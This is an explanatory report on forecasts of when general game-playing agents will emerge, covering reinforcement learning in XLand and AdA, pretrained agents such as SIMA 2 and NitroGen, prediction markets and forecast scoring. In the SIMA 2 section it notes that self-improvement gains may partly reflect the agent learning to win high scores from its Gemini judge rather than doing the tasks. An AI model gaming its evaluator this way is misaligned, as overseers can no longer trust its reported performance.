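# Forecasts of when general-purpose agents will emerge in virtual environments

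## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

A general agent is a single AI system that performs well on many different tasks, including tasks outside its training. A virtual environment is a computer-run world, such as a video game or a physics simulator, in which an agent acts and sees the results. Since at least the 2010s, researchers and forecasters have tried to predict when an agent will be able to handle almost any task in such a world, and they have often put the date five to ten years away. These forecasts are hard to compare because "almost any task" has meant anything from a new puzzle in one simulated playground to every game that people play. A predicted date is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the forecaster had in mind.

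### Agents and environments

Much of the work behind these forecasts uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The environment produces an observation, often the image on a screen, and the agent responds with an action. The environment then computes what happens next and returns a new observation, sometimes with a reward, a number that marks the outcome as good or bad. A learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the agent, and the cycle repeats. In DeepMind Lab, a 3D world that DeepMind (2016) built for such research, the agent sees a first-person view as pixels, steers with thrusters, and may pick up a reward such as a green apple.

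A reward carries much less information than the labels in supervised learning, where people mark the right answer for every training example. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a single reward signal, winning or losing, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of the 2021 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). A programmer usually has to define the reward, and usually for one kind of task, which helps explain why so many agents trained with rewards became specialists.

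An agent can also enter the loop with skill it gained elsewhere. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to play by imitating player actions in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Google DeepMind (2025) built its game agent SIMA 2 on Gemini, a pretrained model. A pretrained model is a large model that first learns to predict text, images or video, and that engineers then adapt to other tasks. All these agents observe and act in the same way once inside a game. Forecasters disagree about which source of skill will advance agents the most.

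The environments include games, physics simulators and copies of software. Games have the longest history. The Arcade Learning Environment gives researchers a programming interface to a few dozen Atari 2600 games, and *Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018) notes that it runs them at thousands of frames per second. Physics simulators such as MuJoCo compute how bodies move and collide, and researchers use them for control problems like getting a jointed figure to walk. Among the software environments, OpenAI's *Universe*, a platform from 2016, could use any existing program without access to its internals, because the agent sent mouse movements and keystrokes as a person would. *The Future of Reinforcement Learning Environments in AI Development* describes a simulated browser in which an agent must buy socks on Amazon and can get lost in the menus or overspend.

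Programmers wrote the rules for all of these. The remaining kind, a learned world model, is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, so that an agent can practise in the predicted environment. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for using such models where each real action is expensive, as with robots or scientific experiments. However, a learned model can imitate the real environment incorrectly, and an agent may then learn the mistake.

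Environments also differ in what makes them hard. Juliani and colleagues separate four sources of difficulty: what the agent must perceive, how it must move, how intricate the task is, and whether it has to deal with other agents. Go is very hard only because of its task, since its visuals are trivial and it has no physics. An agent that has mastered "games" can therefore be broadly competent at handling one of these difficulties and incapable of handling the rest.

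### A ladder of generality

The best single guide to what a claim of generality means is how much the agent's test differs from its training. By this measure, most claims fall into one of four levels.

At the lowest level of generality, one algorithm learns many games, but researchers train it afresh for each. AlphaZero started from little more than the rules and beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that it trained separately on each game. AI100 makes the same point about AlphaGo, whose general training method produced a specialized player.

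At the next level, a single agent faces new tasks within one family of worlds. The usual example is the agents DeepMind trained in XLand, which generates 3D playgrounds with changing layouts and goals. These worlds share the same physics and controls, so the agent does not have to relearn how to move each time the goal changes.

At the next level up, a single agent plays commercial games that were not in its training. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent that sees only raw pixels and acts through keyboard and mouse, trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* that was absent from its training. Zou also reports hours of meaningful progress in entirely new games such as *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*, but does not claim that the agent finished any of them. Finishing the expansion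 is more striking, but the new games are a fairer test of generality because an expansion keeps most of the controls and mechanics of its base game.

At the highest level, an agent learns any game about as fast as a person does. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for other people, and compares the machine with a typical player who gets the same amount of play. The agent has to learn while it plays, because skill from training is not enough. Zou identifies this as a remaining weakness of Lumine 2, whose recurring failures point to problems with memory and in-context learning, the ability to pick up something new within a session without retraining.

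Results on the top rung improved a lot during 2026, though on different tests. Ying and colleagues gave seven models 100 small games, adapted from popular App Store and Steam titles, with two minutes of play in each. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, even though the software paused the game every second to let it think. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and reached 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the rest. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The games require learning during play but no quick reactions, and they resemble only a small share of the games people play.

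The same result shows how much an agent's performance depends on the harness, the software that links a model to a game and supplies its tools and memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people seeing the game for the first time, and that 100% means matching or beating them on every level. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also finds that game-playing results are sensitive to the harness. The choice of harness alone may therefore determine whether a forecast about what "an AI" will do comes true, unless the forecaster has specified in advance which harnesses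 are allowed.

Forecasts that sound alike often sit on different rungs. Manifold, a site where users bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability, has hosted at least three that could each pass in conversation for "an AI that can play any new game":

- Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* sits close to the top rung. The agent gets no practice and must match an amateur who has had none either, though it may improve about ten times more slowly. The price stood at 47% in April 2026.
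- Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* set its deadline at the end of 2025 and allows an hour in an unfamiliar type of game before the agent must reach human level, which is nearer to the rung of unseen commercial games.
- Manifold's *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play* covers family board games, with the rules supplied. That is new tasks within one family of worlds, and bettors put it at 51% by 2027 and 77% by 2030.

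### Reading a date

A forecaster who names a single year is usually summarizing a range of possible dates. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, users answer a "when" question with a probability curve over dates. The site combines these answers into a community prediction, a median that, according to Metaculus, gives more weight to recent forecasts. The event has a 50% chance of happening by the median date, a 25% chance by the lower quartile, and a 75% chance by the upper quartile.

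Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) is a question about finishing one puzzle game on the first run. Its eighteen forecasters gave a 25% chance that an agent would win before March 2027 (the lower quartile), a 50% chance by July 2029 (the median), and a 25% chance that it would take until after April 2033 (the upper quartile). Quoting only the 2029 median leaves out the six-year range between the quartiles, and a win in 2028 or 2032 would be consistent with the forecast.

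A crowd forecast can also become outdated. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning that Atari game in under half an hour. In May 2025, the forecast's lower quartile was March 2025, two months earlier. Some forecasters must have thought that a qualifying system already existed, or had not updated their forecasts.

Even an accurately quoted median can mislead readers about the shape of a forecast. In *Delegate a forecast* (2020), the research organisation Ought offered to make forecasts on request. One reader asked when an AI would play random computer games about as well as a casual player trying them for the first time. The games would be a roughly representative sample from the Steam store and absent from the AI's training data. One participant gave a 38% chance by the end of 2026 and a median of about 2040, which leaves only 12 percentage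 points for the roughly fourteen years in between. The participant reasoned that progress came from buying ever more computing power, that spending could not go on growing tenfold a year, and that if the money ran out before AI reached this level, the field would have to wait for new ideas. The median alone makes this forecast sound sceptical and hides the large probability it put on the near term.

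A forecast's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it comes true. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents specific, rigorous criteria as a basic requirement of every question, and readers who look only at a question's title will often misunderstand it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the main source of confusion, because AGI usually means a system with something like the full range of human intellectual abilities, which covers far more than virtual worlds. The criteria for Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, combine a Turing test and a school mathematics exam with exploring every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so an agent that could play every game on Steam might still fail. In late October 2025, the median forecast for this "weakly general" system was October 2027. A separate question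 about a "general" system had a median of June 2033, with quartiles at October 2028 and June 2045.

AGI forecasts can still inform the narrower forecast. If AGI includes the ability to learn any game, a general game-playing agent should arrive no later than AGI. Ought's forecaster reasoned this way in 2020, treating AGI timelines as a bound on an otherwise very uncertain guess. But the arrival of a general game-playing agent would not imply that AGI had arrived.

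Relative dates have to be converted to calendar years before anyone can check them. "Five to ten years" means 2021 to 2026 if said in 2016, and 2026 to 2031 if said in 2021. In December 2026, the earlier forecast can almost be judged, but the later one has up to five years left. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reported that OpenAI's goal for Universe was a single agent able to "quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments". That describes something close to the top rung, but it has no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

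### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is known, the Brier score measures how close a forecast came. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The 38% from Ought's thread works out as follows:

- if the event happens by the end of 2026, (0.38 − 1)² ≈ 0.38 (the match with the forecast itself is a coincidence);
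- if it does not, (0.38 − 0)² ≈ 0.14.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so this forecaster beats a coin only if the event fails to happen.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The choice of *p* doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Shading a forecast towards caution or drama therefore makes the expected score worse.

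*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives an average score of 0.127 for the site's community predictions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. The Metaculus average should not be ranked against the other two, because the questions differed and easy questions produce low scores. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 38% chance happen quite often. A forecaster's record becomes informative only over many questions, and forecasts about general agents in virtual worlds are few and slow to resolve.

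### Where the forecasters part

Forecasters hold three broad views of how and when general agents will emerge. Some expect reinforcement learning to produce them, given enough varied virtual worlds. Others expect pretrained models to become general agents first, because they start with knowledge from text and video that an agent learning from scratch would have to discover for itself. A third group thinks both forecasts are too early. Forecasters disagree about whether training agents in virtual environments is really cheap, whether testing them there is safe, whether the agents of 2026 already meet criteria that forecasters wrote years earlier, and how much forecasters' track record justifies trusting them.

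## The view that reinforcement learning in virtual worlds will produce general agents

Researchers who hold this view expect agents to develop general skills through practice. An agent that meets enough different tasks cannot memorise a solution to each one, so it does best by learning habits that work across many of them, such as exploring, experimenting and recognising success. If a program generates the tasks, they never run out, and progress depends mainly on how much computing power is used for practice. DeepMind's XLand experiments, published in 2021 and 2023, tested much of this argument.

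### The argument from reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the boldest version of this view, proposing that the abilities people call intelligent all serve to maximise reward from the environment. One example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. Nobody needs to specify these abilities one by one, because avoiding hunger requires all of them. By the same reasoning, the paper argues that a single reward in a rich enough world should produce a general agent, one that can pursue a great variety of subgoals.

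Proponents of this view cite AlphaZero as their main evidence. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all these skills together from a reward for winning. When applied to chess, the same method produced different skills, including king safety and piece mobility.

Silver and colleagues describe the step from Go to worlds as complex as the natural one as a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs to reach a given level of skill, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They give no date, and nobody could derive one from the conjecture because it does not address speed.

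A review in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeated its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply, objected to the reliance on a scalar (single-number) reward. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of many objectives. For forecasting, the vagueness is the bigger problem. Almost any skilled behaviour can be seen in hindsight as maximising some reward, so the hypothesis rules out very little. Researchers can, however, test whether trial and error in a rich world produces a general agent at an affordable cost.

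Producing general agents through reinforcement learning requires a rich virtual world, and *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes that an algorithm should build it. In what Clune calls the "manual AI approach", researchers design the components of an intelligent system and then combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn how to produce general AI by itself. It would learn the agent's architecture, learn the learning algorithm, and generate effective environments to learn in. Clune's precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. He writes that AI-generating algorithms "may be the fastest path" to general AI, but allows that the manual approach could get there first, and he gives no year.

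### How XLand generates worlds and games

XLand is a large-scale attempt at the third pillar. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the behaviour of any other players.

The generator builds each world by picking the size of a rectangular grid and filling it with ready-made 3D tiles, under rules that keep the playable areas connected. It then adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and places up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. Even a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 distinct layouts.

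A game gives each player a goal, which the generator assembles from true-or-false relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, and the negations of these. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. If φᵢⱼ(*s*) equals 1 when relation *j* of option *i* holds in state *s*, and 0 otherwise, the reward at that moment is

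*r*(*s*) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(*s*).

The minimum equals 1 only when every relation in an option holds, and the maximum equals 1 when at least one option is complete. The agent receives this reward at every time step. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so the highest possible score is 900.

This small language can describe many games. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player: the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. With about 200 basic relations, and goals made up of three options of three relations each, Stooke and colleagues calculate that the language can describe more than 10^37 different two-player games.

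The agent receives a first-person image, its own goal and a signal of whether it is holding something. It does not receive the other players' goals. It also does not receive its own reward during play, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

### How XLand chooses tasks and trains generations

A task drawn at random from such a large space is usually too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The system therefore tries out each candidate first. It plays ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a control player that acts at random, and it accepts the task only if three conditions hold:

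1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent reliably beats the random player, so its actions make a difference and the task is within reach.
3. The random player scores badly on average, so luck is not enough.

In an example from Stooke and colleagues, a task might pass if the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, the agent never scores above 450, and the random player averages less than 5.

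The thresholds that work best early in training may stall learning later, so the system adjusts them too. It trains a population of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent does at least as well as another across the range of validation tasks, and better somewhere in that range, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changes the copy's thresholds. DeepMind calls this population based training.

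The outermost training loop ran over five generations. Each new generation learned partly by copying the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of opponents and partners. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing what they had done, then for reaching the goal again. This encouraged the agents to interact with the world, whereas an ordinary reward can discourage an agent from touching anything once it is scoring. The third generation switched to the ordinary reward.

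DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks, across roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. At 7.5 steps per second of game time, that is about 845 years of play. Stooke and colleagues trained each agent on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips at around 50,000 steps per second, more than 6,000 times faster than real time. At that rate, 845 years of play takes under seven weeks. This is the best argument for treating compute as the main limit, because anyone who can pay for the chips can give an agent centuries of experience.

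However, DeepMind's experiments with parts of the method removed show that compute was not enough and that the results also depended on techniques people had invented. With the full method, first-generation agents earned some reward on 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Without task selection and the do-and-undo reward, they learned nothing useful. In later generations, removing task selection alone cut performance on the harder tasks by about 65%. Removing population based training cut it by about 20%, and also removing a specialised network design cut it by roughly another 30%.

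### How DeepMind scored the agents

The test set paired each of 1,678 world and game combinations with each of seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks, none of them used in training. DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill.

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, because 300 points might be excellent in one and poor in another. DeepMind therefore divided the new agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on the strongest mixture of agents it had trained so far. A result of 100% means matching the best known agents, not necessarily playing perfectly or at a human level.

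An average would also hide total failures, so DeepMind sorted each agent's scores from worst to best and compared agents at every percentile up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high at each of these percentiles and higher at one or more. An agent that was expert at 40% of the games but scored zero on the rest would have zeros at every percentile up to the median, so it would rank below an agent that was mediocre at all of them.

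| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The 10th percentile is the most informative row, because it shows how the agent did near the bottom of its range. Some of the gain came from the switch to the ordinary reward after the second generation. The top row is a lenient measure, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count. Almost all the tasks on which the agent never scored were impossible for people too, for example because they required an unwilling opponent to pick something up. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on the 42 handwritten tasks.

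### What the XLand agent could not do

The handwritten tasks included situations that the generator could never produce, and the agent had mixed results in them. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, although every training world had the ramps it needed. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues caution that the throwing may be a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when nothing else works, and DeepMind adds that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental".

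The agent never scored on several others:

- In the gap tasks, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent had to build a ramp across. It fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a place from which a player could not escape.
- Some tasks needed several ramps in a row to climb several floors. The agent could sometimes manage one.
- In another task, the co-player followed the agent around, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. Success required experimenting with how the other player behaved, which the agent did not do.

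After 100 million further training steps on a single task, the agent learned to lead the follower in an easier version of that task. Across a selection of handwritten tasks, this extra training raised the average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached only 9%, so broad practice had given the agent a head start. Stooke and colleagues describe the extra training as taking about 30 minutes, but that is computing time. In game time it is about five months of continuous play, which is slow by human standards for learning a two-minute game.

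### AdA and learning within minutes

DeepMind addressed this weakness with its next agent, AdA, which learns a new task while playing it, with no change to its neural network. The company's Adaptive Agents Team presented AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

The team first made the worlds less predictable. XLand 2.0 adds "production rules" for how objects react with one another. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The generator can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent must discover it by experiment. These rules bring the number of possible tasks above 10^40.

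The team then changed what earns reward in an episode. During training, the agent plays the same task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each time. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can use the first attempt to find out which objects react and apply that knowledge in later ones. Training over a huge number of tasks therefore favours networks whose memory works as a learning algorithm. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn from reward. It comes close to Clune's second pillar, though people still designed AdA's architecture.

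Task selection also became more refined. One filter compared the agent with a player that did nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the score the agent got and the score it could have got. The team measured regret on the agent's last attempt, because the agent has nothing left to learn from a task that it fails at first and then masters. Agents whose memory used attention, the mechanism inside language models, could adapt in this world, while agents with a standard recurrent network could not.

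AdA adapted to unseen, handwritten tasks within minutes of play, as quickly as trained human players. The Adaptive Agents Team also found that performance rose in a regular way with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the richness of the training tasks. Enlarging the network and lengthening its memory mostly takes more compute, which fits the optimists' view, but richer tasks require someone to design a richer generator. AdA learned about as fast as the highest level of generality requires, but only in worlds that shared one set of controls and one kind of physics.

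### From one family of worlds to others

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from success on new tasks within XLand to success anywhere else. Critics pointed this out as soon as the first results appeared. TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* concluded that the method would let agents generalise to various tasks "in the same environment", given a complex enough world and a lot of money for computing. It noted that an agent with expert skill at *StarCraft 2* can't play *Warcraft 3*, a game with similar mechanics, at any level of competence.

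The article quotes experts on both sides. Chris Nicholson, the chief executive of Pathmind, compared the agents to toddlers who take things out of a cupboard and put them back, learning skills that serve many later goals. Sathyanaraya Raghavachary of the University of Southern California called XLand "more of the same" and argued that agents would not need 200 billion steps to do well if they understood the structure of their tasks.

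AdA's results weakened Raghavachary's argument about steps. A long training run can produce an agent that then learns new tasks in minutes, so the length of the run is weak evidence of how the finished agent learns. Humans also start life with the results of a long evolution. The objection about staying in one environment has held up much better, because DeepMind tested AdA in XLand too.

Stooke and colleagues gave all XLand tasks the same controls, viewpoint, gadgets and physics. A commercial game can change all of these at once, and add menus, written instructions, an inventory and a plot. The chasm was a far smaller change, and the 2021 agent could not handle it at all. The XLand results therefore support the claim that an agent becomes about as general as the task generator it was trained on, but the optimists need a stronger claim.

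Later work is consistent with this narrower claim. The agents that had made progress in unfamiliar commercial games by 2026, such as Lumine 2, started from recorded human play or a pretrained model rather than learning from reward alone in generated worlds. Researchers have tried to make the training worlds more varied, using generators of physics puzzles such as Kinetix and learned world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie. If they succeed, the argument from XLand becomes much stronger, but the main limit would then be the variety of the worlds, with compute second. DeepMind's 2021 announcement described its training process as limited only by the expressivity of the environment and of the agent's network.

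### The dates attached to this view

The leading advocates of learning by reward have mostly avoided giving dates. Silver and Sutton (2025) come closest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which predicts that agents will soon learn mainly from their own interactions and that the resulting data will far exceed what humans have produced. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof checker. They call the transition "imminent" but give no year, so the forecast can't be scored.

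Silver and Sutton also concede that the game-playing agents of the 2010s "did not leap the gap" from simulators, where problems are closed and rewards are precise, to open-ended reality. The experience they have in mind comes largely from the real world, with rewards such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or measured levels of carbon dioxide. They note that a drug trial cannot finish overnight, and that such delays may slow progress. Simulation avoids these delays, as XLand's 845 years of play in under seven weeks shows, but agents can learn from a simulator only what its designers put into it.

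The two authors have since joined separate companies. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* connects the company to the 2025 essay and describes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Huang and Lin explain why their firm, Sequoia, invested in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The system will have no pretraining and no human examples, and will learn "in a world built to teach it", which makes it the purest version of the view in this section.

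Huang and Lin's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when DeepMind removed the human data. That is a large improvement, but Go has a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, which most real-world tasks lack.

Ineffable Intelligence has plenty of resources to try this. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported a deal in June for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that by September the company was worth $5 billion and its new cofounders included Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on XLand. Huang and Lin still call the timeline to superintelligence "uncertain".

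Sutton has moved further away from simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student, Khurram Javed. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it runs. This is a serious objection to training robots or AI scientists purely in simulation. It matters less for the forecasts in this report, which concern agents that only have to master virtual environments.

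Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gives dates, but for AGI in general. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In May 2026 he told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that it could arrive in four years or even sooner. He still broadly expected it around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, so the early end of his range moved by only about a year. The larger change is that his headline estimate no longer included the years after 2030.

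Hassabis attributed the change to the progress of AI agents and to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He said the major step still to come was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems substantially speed up their own development. So far he saw only a "soft" form of it, in coding agents that make engineers more productive. He did not mention virtual worlds among the reasons he gave Axios, even though his company builds them and trains agents in them. His date is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in virtual worlds is the route to AGI. But if his AGI could learn any game, his date puts an upper bound of about 2030 on the narrower forecast.

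## The view that pretrained models will produce them first

Supporters of the rival view expect the first general agent to be a model pretrained on human text, images, video and recorded play. On this view, virtual worlds matter less than they did in XLand, where the agent gained all its skill by practising in them. They serve mainly to teach the model to turn what it has already learned into key presses, and to test whether it can. Progress with this approach includes Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, the Nvidia-led NitroGen, and Lumine 2, which appeared in December 2026.

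### Why pretraining shortens the forecast

An agent that learns only from reward must find a rewarded action by chance before it can learn to repeat it. If a door needs a key from another room, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it happens to carry the key to the door. A pretrained model has processed a lot of text in which keys open doors, so it can try this immediately. Forecasters who assume pretraining can therefore leave out the years an agent would need to discover such facts by trial and error.

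Lumine 2 learned from about 14 months of gameplay, while the XLand agent learned from 845 years, roughly 700 times as much. This comparison understates Lumine 2's training data because it omits the text and images that went into its base model. But another company had already paid for that pretraining, for reasons unrelated to games. Each time a lab releases a better base model, developers of game agents get better vision, language and planning at little cost. A forecaster who holds this view can therefore base the date on the progress of general-purpose models, which has been fast.

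However, pretraining alone has not produced agents that can play with a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested ordinary Gemini models on its game tasks, after considerable work on the prompts. The small Flash-Lite model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model on 7.0%. The team concluded that pretraining on language and images does not produce skilled action in a 3D world, which requires separate training.

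Newer models had a similar problem in *Apprentice* (2026), which compared agents on nine games. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at a tile-matching puzzle but averaged only 18.1% across the nine. An agent trained on the games, with expert programs as demonstrators and judges, averaged 57.8%. The interface also matters. The agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) had no special training for the game, but they controlled their players by writing programs. The view is therefore most plausible if it means pretraining plus a modest amount of game training, at least for agents that have to play as people do.

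### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 receives 720p video of the screen and an instruction, and it writes text that a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It gets no data from inside the game, unlike Claude in its Pokémon stream. It can also produce speech to the user and private reasoning. When a user asked it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It inherited these abilities from Gemini.

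The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite because a larger model would have reacted too slowly, and then trained it in two stages. The first was imitation learning (also called behaviour cloning), in which a model learns to reproduce recorded human actions. The recordings came from three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. In some sessions, a person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person played while another gave live instructions.

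Recordings of play don't contain the player's thoughts, so the SIMA Team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to accompany a small number of good examples. The team also mixed in ordinary pretraining data to protect the model's existing abilities, but this worked only partly. After both stages, the model scored 8% lower than the original on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and almost 20% lower on graduate-level science. The team calls these losses minor, but they matter for an approach that relies on what the base model has already learned.

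The second stage was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. People proposed most of the tasks after exploring from random starting points, and the team then removed those that a person could not finish within the time limit. Even in this stage, human ideas and ability largely determined what the agent practised.

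On tasks in its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and came close to experienced human players. Time limits, as short as three seconds on some tasks, helped narrow the gap with human players, who did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2 remained clearly weaker than people at combat and gathering resources.

The more important test for forecasts used *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village, and 50 types of task in *Minecraft*. The team had kept both games out of training. SIMA 1 managed two of the *Minecraft* task types and SIMA 2 managed 26. *ASKA* is the cleaner test, because Gemini could have learned from the large amount of material about *Minecraft* on the web, whereas *ASKA* only became available in June 2024.

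The SIMA Team also recruited video game players who had never tried *Minecraft* or *ASKA*. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against reading much into the comparison. First attempts also don't show how quickly people learn, which is their main advantage. The team had to rely on first attempts because players learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and then no longer counted as beginners.

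SIMA 2 can improve in a new game too, but by a slower process that changes the model itself:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

SIMA 2 began with successful scores on less than a quarter of a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks and ended with successful scores on all of them. Its average score rose above that of people who had played the game for several hours. The Gemini-based judge that supplied the rewards also produced these final scores, so some of the gain may reflect skill at getting high scores from the judge rather than at the tasks. In a separate, more convincing trial, a person gave instructions to the agent that had practised in *ASKA*. It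 advanced much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3, Google DeepMind's learned world model. After practising in urban scenes, SIMA 2 also improved on most of the test tasks in natural ones. The tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so the result shows better navigation in unfamiliar places but gives little evidence about learning new rules.

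### NitroGen

*NitroGen* tests how much an agent can learn from imitation without reward or language. Most gameplay videos don't show which buttons the player pressed, but some players overlay a picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press buttons. The *NitroGen* team collected 71,000 hours of such videos. Software located the gamepad in each video, and a neural network read the buttons and joysticks from it, with an average accuracy of 96% on buttons.

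The team then covered the gamepad picture so that the model couldn't copy the answer from the screen. It also discarded stretches in which the player did little, because training on them made the model too passive. The remaining 40,000 hours are spread very unevenly across games. Fifteen games contributed over 1,000 hours each, together more than a third of the data. Action role-playing games and platformers account for over half, and strategy games are scarce.

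The model has about 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which makes it tiny beside a modern language model. It looks at a single frame and produces the next 16 actions at once. It learns to do this by turning noise into actions. During training, the system takes a recorded sequence of actions *a*, random noise *ε* and a number *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

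*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*.

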